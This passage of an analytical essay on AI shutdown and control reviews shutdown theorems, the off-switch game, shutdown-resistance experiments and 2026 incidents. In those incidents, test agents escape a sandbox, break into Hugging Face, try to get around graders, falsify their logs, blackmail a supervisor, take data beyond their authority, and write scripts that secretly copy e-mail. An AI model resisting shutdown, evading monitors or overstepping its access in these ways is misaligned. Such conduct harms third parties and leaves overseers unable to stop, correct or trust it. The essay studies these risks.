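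These are theorems, so the dispute is about whether their assumptions fit real systems. They assume an optimal agent in a finite world, and the shutdown result also assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. The theorems also count each shuffle of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of the gaps between these assumptions and real systems. Learned policies are rarely optimal, agents in real tasks usually see only part of the world, and designers try to choose good rewards rather than random ones. They still expect the main conclusions to carry over. They also conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

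Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, since an agent could want to stay on to save the whales. He also offers a thought experiment that replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this works, in which case the danger has an easy fix, or a sensible agent would see that the dream states are much the same and value them alike. In the second case, we can predict little about what an agent will do from the number of states. The original argument relied on counting states, so its result depends on how the modeller divides up the world.

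He also points out that an agent maximizes its own rewards, not a shuffled version of them. If its reward is highest for being off, it will switch off, no matter how many shuffles would have kept it running. A defender could say that we would be lucky to get such an agent, since slightly different training might have produced one that stays on. That would follow if training picked among the shuffles more or less at random, but nobody has shown that it does.

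Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to close this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider an agent whose learned rewards work perfectly in training, and which then meets a situation from which it can reach only unfamiliar states. Suppose its learned rewards favour shutdown there. If the reward of the "off" state is swapped with that of a state the agent can keep returning to, a sufficiently patient agent will prefer to stay on. The swap changes nothing in the training situations, so both versions of the rewards work equally well in training. When many states can be swapped in this way, far more versions lead the agent to avoid shutdown than to accept it.

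The argument assumes that every version consistent with training is equally likely. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad replies that trained models don't generalize like that. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not steal an unattended albino snake just because albino snakes never came up. He seems right, so counting the versions consistent with training cannot settle how trained models behave. Their behavior depends on how they generalize from training. A model that has had much practice at finishing tasks and very little at abandoning them might well generalize in the wrong way. Thorstad agrees that giving models more experience with shutdown requests during training would be a good idea.

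The theorems therefore provide only modest support for Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones. They explain why a reason to avoid shutdown can arise without anyone designing it, but not how often training produces an agent that acts on that reason.

### The off-switch game

A machine might have a reason to keep its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a game between a human and a robot in which the robot wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can take an action without consulting the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off for a payoff of zero. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

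If the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the human will block the action exactly when it is harmful, and the robot doesn't want to cause harm. If the robot thinks the action could be either helpful or harmful, waiting is strictly better, because the robot treats the human's decision as information about its own goal.

Human error changes this, as a simple version with two outcomes shows. Say that the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, where p is at least one half. Acting at once is worth

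10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1).

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong call with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e, and a bad one slips through with probability e. Deferring is therefore worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e.

Deferring is worth more than acting only if e is less than 1 − p. A robot that is 60 per cent confident should defer to anyone who errs less than 40 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent confidence it should defer only to someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. If the human is a careful official who is wrong in one case out of 20, then at 60 per cent confidence acting is worth 2 and deferring to her is worth 5.5. At 99 per cent, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so the robot has a reason to bypass her.

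The robot has less reason to defer as its confidence rises above the human's reliability. Sometimes this is desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But p is the robot's own estimate, and an overconfident robot may bypass a human whose oversight would have helped. If it is 99 per cent confident but such actions are in fact good only 75 per cent of the time, it will act at once and get 5 on average, whereas deferring to the same official would have averaged 7.

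The game also leaves a lot out:

- It assumes that the robot wants what the human wants. A misaligned system may have no interest in what her decision reveals, and this is the system that people most need to stop.
- The human understands the proposal. If the robot chooses what she gets to see, it can affect how often she errs.
- Waiting is free. An agent that handles thousands of benefit payments an hour would pay for every pause.
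- There is one human and one decision. In a long working relationship the machine could learn from each answer, become more confident, and have less reason to ask next time.

My constant e is a crude model of the human's mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mainly when little is at stake, and a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues call those assumptions typically unrealistic in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). They solve the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and find that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

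### Corrigibility and the shutdown theorems

A machine that defers to humans only while it expects them to judge better is safe only as long as that expectation lasts. Corrigibility is a stronger property. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, define it as a system's cooperation with "what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Because the creators decide what counts as corrective, the system must cooperate even when it thinks they are making a mistake.

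Thorstad lists the four conditions that the original proposal sets for a corrigible system. It tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. These conditions correspond fairly well to the steps of an intervention. Honesty protects people's ability to notice harm and decide how to respond, tolerance lets them act on that decision, and the last two conditions keep future corrections possible.

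Rewarding the system for shutting down creates problems whatever the size of the reward. Suppose that the system expects 100 points from carrying on. If shutdown is worth 80 points, it has a reason to block the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 120, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving. At exactly 100, the system is indifferent and has no reason to repair a broken button. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, indifference was the best that Soares and colleagues could achieve. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the institute where several of them worked, states that nobody had yet shown that any proposal met all the conditions.

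A system may also obey a shutdown order without fully shutting down. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes the system's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, and counts the system as shut down only if any subagents have stopped too. The logistics system obeyed when its operator suspended it, but by this definition it was not shut down, because a subordinate agent kept issuing orders.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made the difficulty more precise in *The shutdown problem* (2024). The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents which satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often fail to meet these requirements.

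One theorem, as Thorstad sets it out, concerns an agent that can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are orderly (for example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), that it plans by working backwards from what it expects to do later, and that it cares only about the results of tampering, not about tampering itself. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice to influence the button, according to *The Shutdown Problem*, another version of Thornley's abstract. This is a problem because patience is part of what makes an agent useful for long projects.

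Thorstad answers with the example of his dog, who prefers eating something disgusting to not eating it but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI system might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once somebody asks. The request is evidence that carrying on would be dangerous, and a system that cares about people's wishes will also mind disobeying them. Thornley argues that we can't expect to build agents that always do what we want, but Thorstad thinks this is far from showing that they would ignore an emphatic warning and cause an existential catastrophe.

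I find this persuasive about the dog, but for a machine it assumes, as the off-switch game does, that the system cares what people want and is unsure enough for the request to change its decision. Thorstad is also arguing only about existential catastrophe, and people can lose the ability to correct a system that does much less damage. The agents in the benefits agency could care about human welfare and still carry on after a stop order if they were confident that the official who sent it had misread the figures.

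### Proposed remedies and their price

Thornley's own remedy is to drop one of the usual assumptions about preferences. His agents have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent prefers three coins in five steps to one coin in five steps, but has no preference between any two-step run and any five-step run. It therefore works hard in whatever time it has and, by its own preferences, gains nothing from giving anything up to change how long that is. Cullen and colleagues trained agents on this principle in small grid worlds, with rewards that encouraged them to vary the length of their runs. According to Thorstad, the agents scored close to the maximum both for randomizing between lengths and for collecting coins within each length.

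He objects to how much the agent gives up. In his example, the agent has two steps but can press a button to get three more, which would let it collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but Thornley's presses it only some of the time, even if the extra coins number in the millions, so the loss has no upper limit. The loss seems less serious when people can extend the run themselves, since they would presumably like to keep deciding how long a system operates. It would matter more in jobs where the system has to keep itself running, for instance by saving power to get through the night.

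Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose instead giving a system the final goal of being shut down. If it escaped control, it would shut itself down rather than harm anyone, so its escape would work as a tripwire. Soares and colleagues had objected that such a system would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious. Their argument is strongest when the system can shut itself down, because it then doesn't need anyone else to do it.

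*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas. It treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI system assists a human, and requires that once the human has given the order to shut down, the system always has a better option than blocking it. "Non-Archimedean" utilities allow one consideration to outrank another however large the second becomes, so no number of coins could outweigh an order to stop.

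### Palisade's experiments and the argument over them

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. As Thorstad describes the design, the researchers gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, the model learned that running the command again would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

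In this version the models had a task and a warning that something would interrupt it, but no instruction to accept shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Adding that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task only brought Grok 4 down to 67 per cent. Telling it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction brought it down to 2 per cent.

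These figures come from Thorstad, but Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter instructions. The figures may differ because Palisade tested the instruction both in the user's message and in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Either way, small changes in wording or placement had large effects.

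Researchers at Google DeepMind thought that this was the whole point. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, built a similar test for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the reasoning it wrote out before acting. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's. Anything other than immediately running the command that led to shutdown counted as non-compliance, even if the model was only trying to save its answers. They ran 1,000 episodes of each version:

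| What Gemini 2.5 Pro knew | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown would interrupt the task, with no advance instruction | 7% |
| It had to allow shutdown if a warning came | 84% |
| Shutdown took precedence over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Shutdown would come only after the task was finished | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their episodes. If the models had a strong drive to survive, they should have resisted when threatened with deletion or when the shutdown came after the work was done. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were trying to finish what they treated as their main task, without a clear indication of which instruction took priority. They also found reasoning about whether the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle in 33 per cent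 of Gemini's non-compliant episodes in the original version, and in 89 per cent of the smaller number of non-compliant episodes where it had an instruction to comply.

Palisade's researchers answered that ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation", Live Science reports, because some resistance survived very explicit instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their test and agreed that these worked less well than their own prompts. The two groups' views are closer than the headlines suggested. Palisade attributes much of the behaviour to something like a drive to complete tasks, and never claimed to have found a general survival drive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda allow that models may have a mild preference for self-preservation that this test is too noisy to detect.

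People still disagree about what the behaviour means, as the comments on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post show. One commenter argues that a model which blocks shutdown to finish its maths is following the reasoning that people have worried about for decades. On this view, the model doesn't need a lasting wish to survive, because it can work out afresh in each task that staying on is useful. Another replies that a goal the user has just given the model is importantly different from one it carries from task to task, because people can limit the first by adding a sentence to the instructions, whereas a lasting goal might override that sentence.

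I think both are right about different risks. If the problem comes from the task, clear instructions help a lot. But in an emergency, an operator is stuck with the instructions the agent already has, and few people plan for interruption when they write a task description. Rajamanoharan and Nanda themselves describe the result as evidence of a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends any harm.

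In an Anthropic experiment recounted by Thorstad, a Claude 4 model read fictional e-mails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to a passage from the study quoted in the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would pursue the same priorities. An unfinished task cannot explain this behaviour. The Anthropic researchers suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up, but could not tell how much each contributed.

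### Tests on the models of 2026

Newer models did much better in a test with a different design. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu, Thornley and colleagues (2026) took recordings of agents working on software tasks, cut them off at different points, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what the model did next. The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a notice that production systems were down. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator. They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, three sets of 50 tasks or recorded sessions, six kinds of request and ten cut-off points.

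The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems; 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, where agents work through a command line; and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, which consists of real sessions between developers and coding agents. These rates are far below Palisade's original ones, but the difference isn't evidence of a trend, because Biyani and colleagues explicitly asked the models to stop, while Palisade's original test included no explicit request to stop.

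Biyani and colleagues also ran the requests without any means of checking them, and in separate runs they hid fake stop requests in files that the agent had to read. An agent ought to ignore those, since otherwise anybody could halt it. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were as follows:

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check available | Stopped for a fake request (of 32) |
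|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

A model that readily stops for its operator tends to stop for an impostor too if it can't tell who is asking. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of unsigned requests to stop, but essentially none of those whose signatures it could verify. Part of what looks like resistance is therefore reasonable caution, which operators can reduce by proving who they are.

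However, in the SWE-chat sessions, 61 per cent of the failures to stop came after the model had checked the signed request and confirmed that it was genuine. Some responses gave the reason that the task came first or was nearly finished. After a budget warning that included an instruction to terminate immediately, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These stated reasons may not explain the behaviour, and on SWE-bench about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason.

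In the runs without a signature check, 77 per cent of the non-compliant responses contained no refusal and no request for a delay. The model kept working. An operator who watched only for refusals would have missed most of the non-compliance.

The results also varied by kind of work and by stage of the job, so passing the test in one is not a good guide to passing it in another. Qwen failed to stop in 0.9 per cent of cases on SWE-bench and in 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-chat it ignored 18 per cent of plain requests to stop, although across all the models a notice that the task had been cancelled almost always worked. DeepSeek's failures on SWE-bench rose from 1.6 per cent near the start of the recordings to 6.1 per cent near the end, while Qwen's on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6 per cent to 2.9 per cent.

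### From a test to a system that holds real power

One clear failure in a test of this kind is enough to establish that a particular model can fail to stop under particular conditions. A clean record is harder to interpret. Each model faced 3,000 requests in each setting. Even if a model stopped every time and the trials were independent, its true failure rate could be as high as one in 1,000. The trials reused the same 50 tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger. If 30,000 agents on a platform were ordered to stop, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would leave 30 of them running.

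Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. A model might comply because it thinks someone is watching, or resist because it takes the shutdown for a puzzle, as Gemini sometimes seems to have done. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts already scored above 0.9 before the stop request appeared. The SWE-chat sessions scored 0.43 before it and 0.79 afterwards, about the same as a reference set of transcripts from genuine use. That makes the SWE-chat sessions more convincing, although the scores measure the judges' suspicion rather than that of the model under test.

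Power is the hardest condition to reproduce in a test. ShutdownMod blocked the commands that the models proposed, so a refusal achieved nothing. A system with strong reasons to stay on would comply under those conditions, because resisting would gain it nothing and might lead to its retraining. A corrigible system would also comply, so the test cannot distinguish between them. They would behave differently only once resistance had a real chance of success. Nobody can safely give a system irreversible power over a hospital network or an army to test whether it would give that power back.

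Thorstad draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same limitation. None of Palisade's models faced a situation in which continuing would do serious harm, and a system that understood the danger might be more willing to stop. The effect of clear instructions in the DeepMind experiments gives this idea some support. But the system would have to believe the people who tell it about the danger, and a very confident machine in the off-switch game has little reason to do so.

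The tests also cover only goals that the researchers presented to the model. Biyani and colleagues warn that a goal acquired in training might produce more resistance, and their method does not test for this. It also does not detect an agent that keeps people from wanting to stop it. An agent that manipulated its operator into never sending a stop request would score as fully compliant. The agents in the benefits agency would also pass, without manipulating anyone, because the minister sees a falling error rate and has no reason to send a stop order.

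## Noticing harm and acting in time

The minister responsible for the benefits agency would probably hear about the wrongly closed cases eventually, if only because people who lose their homes talk to journalists. Whether that helps them depends on how long it takes. An intervention comes in time if

N + D + A < H

where N is the time people need to notice the harm, D the time they need to decide what to do, A the time they need to do it, and H the time from the start of the harm until nobody can undo it. Suppose that a claimant loses her flat eight weeks after her payments stop. If the ministry learns of wrong decisions from quarterly appeal statistics, N alone can be 13 weeks, and the minister is too late however decisive she is. If N is one week, legal advice takes three and reopening the cases takes one more, the total is five weeks, and the claimant keeps her flat.

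When one failure causes several harms, the same response can come in time to repair some of them but too late for others. The ministry can pay back lost income years later, but it can't give back a flat that somebody else has moved into.

AI agents make the condition harder to meet. Their speed shortens H. Their numbers lengthen A, because responders have to find and stop every copy, and N, because one bad action is hard to spot among a million ordinary ones. Concealment lengthens N further. Complexity mostly lengthens D, since people who have noticed something odd may be unable to tell whether it is a bug, an attack or the system doing its job. People can save time by pausing the system first and deciding afterwards, but only if a pause causes little disruption, which isn't the case for an agency that pays nine million people.

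### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent must exploit a given software weakness and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal server called Artifactory, and they escaped through that server. OpenAI's technical report dates the main events, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the day Hugging Face cut the agents off.

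| Date (2026, UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agent activity crashes Artifactory; responders discover the compromise and rebuild the server |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
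| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents find 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face production server |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it |
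| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI points to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion at Hugging Face |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all use of the research model mainly responsible |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same model family |

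The roughly 700 agents involved ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, they carried out 7,677 actions on 11 July alone, which is an average of about one every 11 seconds.

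Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model that separates security signals from everyday noise with discovering the intrusion. The company then used its own AI agents to work out what the intruders had done from more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It lost time at the start because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data. Their safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

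The agents downloaded the source code nearly 33 hours after their first command on a production server. Hugging Face responded too late to prevent this, but in time to protect its public models, where it found no sign of tampering. It could not undo the copying, but it did replace the stolen credentials. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

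Hugging Face could only lock the agents out, because they were running on somebody else's computers. Part of the attack also ended without anyone intervening. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July for unknown reasons.

### What went wrong at OpenAI

OpenAI had warnings for weeks. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June the monitoring tool raised an alert within a day of the agents taking over Artifactory, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The staff on call then decided not to stop the run. That decision looks bad in hindsight, but such a test is bound to set off hacking alarms, and the responders had to judge whether these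 agents were hacking more than they should.

On 5 July, after the crash, responders took the server offline and rebuilt it, removed the password that many agents had shared, and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Less than 47 hours after the new server came online, the agents had found another way through it. The leaders of the incident response still did not understand how much the agents were communicating.

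The events of 19 July are the clearest failure of the time condition, because OpenAI noticed the problem before most of the damage to its own systems occurred. The alert came at 12:03. At 14:43 the agents used stolen tokens to read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. At 15:59 the agents took full control of an underlying machine. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert and three minutes after the agents had captured the flag.

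Cleaning up took longer still. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of software containers that the agents had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI learned only then of its part in the other break-in. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two. On 17 July, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

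OpenAI has since set deadlines for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and for responders to a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. On 19 July, meeting these deadlines would have left about an hour and 40 minutes to stop the runs before the agents read the secrets. In August the company was still building a tool to halt every evaluation of a given kind at once, so A remained uncertain. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible given how much the agents wrote down, but OpenAI was assessing its own monitoring and already knew the details of the incident.

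On Stix and colleagues' scale, the incident was a deviation, because it did little economic damage and people contained it. It also meets the UN panel's definition of a loss of control. From 8 July until at least 19 July, OpenAI could not reliably constrain its agents, and for most of that time it did not know it needed to.

### Agents that edited their own records

According to METR, many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not submit these flags, because they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained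 a flag in the wrong way.

One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, therefore assigned others to find ways to get around the scorer. Some tried to replace the target software with a version they could break, while others tried to alter logs or tamper with the grading. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work and was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer operated, rather than to steal the answers, as is commonly reported. METR also understands that OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents feared, so they could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

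In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had falsified its records by making it look as though it ran one command when it had run another, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These statements could both be true if a log can accurately record the command an agent submits while a different command runs. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders, and reports that the agents were highly explicit about their attempted deceptions in their written reasoning.

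### Too much for people to read

Human supervision has two well-known weaknesses. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system reports even when other evidence contradicts it. The other is that there can be too many decisions for people to review. Anthropic's figures for August 2026 imply that its automated monitor checked roughly 940 million of its agents' decisions that month. Having people spend ten seconds on each would have required more than 16,000 full-time reviewers.

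Automated screening reduces the number of actions people must review, but most of the alerts it produces can be false. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging one harmless action in a thousand. Reviewers then receive about 1,009 alerts a day, of which fewer than one in 100 is real. At five minutes each, the alerts take 84 hours to review, a day's work for ten or eleven people. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Dismissing alerts out of habit can look like automation bias, but it may be a reasonable response to so many false alarms, even though it fails when an alert matters.

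The investigators of the Hugging Face incident ran into the same limit. METR sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days in total. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, as well as the agents' messages and files, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI's own review is far larger. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that it covers about 50 petabytes of records and should take months.

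When harm happens within hours, a review that takes months can only help prevent future cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes four incidents from June, three of which OpenAI did not discover until August or September. In one, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its reasoning, but it continued. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, on the reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

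Automated supervisors have failed in these cases too. The grader in the hospital case marked some of the model's responses as correct and others as incorrect, without consistently objecting to how the model had obtained the data. On 6 October another of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. OpenAI has had better results with the reviewer it offers its customers, a second model that checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. In a preliminary test on a sample of recordings from the Hugging Face incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording. Because the test used past events, the agents had no chance to adapt to the reviewer.

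All this evidence comes from live systems and company tests. It shows that people missed things and had far more material than they could read. Only a controlled comparison, in which people review the same decisions with and without a machine's verdict, could show how much they missed because they trusted the machine too much and how much because they lacked time. The difference matters because hiring more reviewers would help with a lack of time but not with misplaced trust.

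### Other incidents in 2026

In a July evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Hindustan Times counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports a tendency towards social engineering (manipulating people to get something from them). The institute isolated the machines within an hour of noticing, much faster than OpenAI, which took five and a half hours to begin stopping its runs.

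The comparison makes the institute look somewhat better than it should. The hour covers D and A but not N, the stage where OpenAI lost the most time. The institute also had 122 runs to watch, a week after OpenAI had publicly described what could happen, whereas OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents before anyone had seen such an attack. Still, the institute's response shows that people can decide and act within an hour when they are prepared. The incident was a briefer deviation than the break-in at Hugging Face.

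Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all during evaluations in which staff had mistakenly connected models to the internet. In one, Opus 4.7 mistook a real business for its fictional target, downloaded the business's user data and deleted some records. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed. These were also deviations, but the owner of deleted records may lose them permanently, however quickly the testers react.

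Outsiders sometimes noticed incidents before the developer disclosed them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the agents' takeover of the German programmers' wiki from its edit history, and that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. Transluce, an AI research organisation, found signs that an agent apparently from OpenAI had attempted a rudimentary hack on a US Department of Education website. This attempt, too, was at most a deviation. Outlook India's *OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up At Govt Sites* reports that it failed and that the agents involved in such cases were often working on ordinary research questions.

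In the most recent case, which OpenAI described on 18 November, an agent was writing a document about health and fitness priorities during a training run on 17 October. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* that when the agent's working memory filled up, it replaced the record of its work with a summary, a routine step known as compaction. The summary was accurate and still described the fitness document, but the agent went looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find one, it assumed that a "colleague" had rebuilt the environment, and it wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised address.

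The agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI's automated monitoring caught the case. No harm had begun, so this was a near miss rather than a deviation. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspects but isn't certain that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material a model reads.

Incidents appear to be getting more frequent. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reports of them, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The Hugging Face break-in was disclosed during those 30 days, and people report more of what they have just learned to look for, so part of the increase may come from closer attention rather than more incidents.

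### Security failures or unintended goals

A security engineer could find little new in the Hugging Face incident. Many workloads shared one password, and users had left access tokens in public. On 19 July the agents exploited a publicly known flaw in a machine's operating system. In a separate run, other agents picked up key material that an earlier intrusion had left where anyone could read it. One commenter on Hugging Face's site argues that the whole attack fits a 2011 model of intrusions and needed no technique that human testers don't already use. OpenAI partly agrees, and holds that the usual principles still apply, such as giving each program only the access it needs and separating systems from one another.

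Those remedies would have helped a great deal. They shorten N by making intrusions easier to see, and lengthen H by giving an intruder more barriers to cross. But the agents also discovered several weaknesses in Artifactory that its maker didn't know about and so couldn't have patched. Defenders have to assume that some barriers will fail and build others that don't depend on them, which is also standard advice but takes more work than fixing a password.

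The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI looks at an earlier stage, training, which can produce goals and behaviours that nobody intended. OpenAI's evidence supports this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident, and that probing of the surrounding infrastructure also increased in one of those runs. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, concludes that a grader that fails to detect cheating rewards it, which makes it more likely next time.

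It is harder to tell whether training gave the agents new goals or only bad habits. The agents at Hugging Face were still trying to pass the test they had been given. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Clear instructions had a similar effect in the shutdown experiments. A fixed aim of breaking out should not disappear so easily. The e-mail scripts fit the panel's view better, because the agent's aim changed even though its summary was correct. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to work on tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs, among other things.

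The security view explains well how far the agents got, but it doesn't explain why agents taking a test tried to get out of the test environment. That question matters for more capable systems, and the panel notes that stopping this activity does not demonstrate that people will keep control over such systems. Better security would not help the minister, because the agents in her benefits agency never break into anything. They close the cases with the access that the ministry gave them.

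## What it takes to shut a harmful system down

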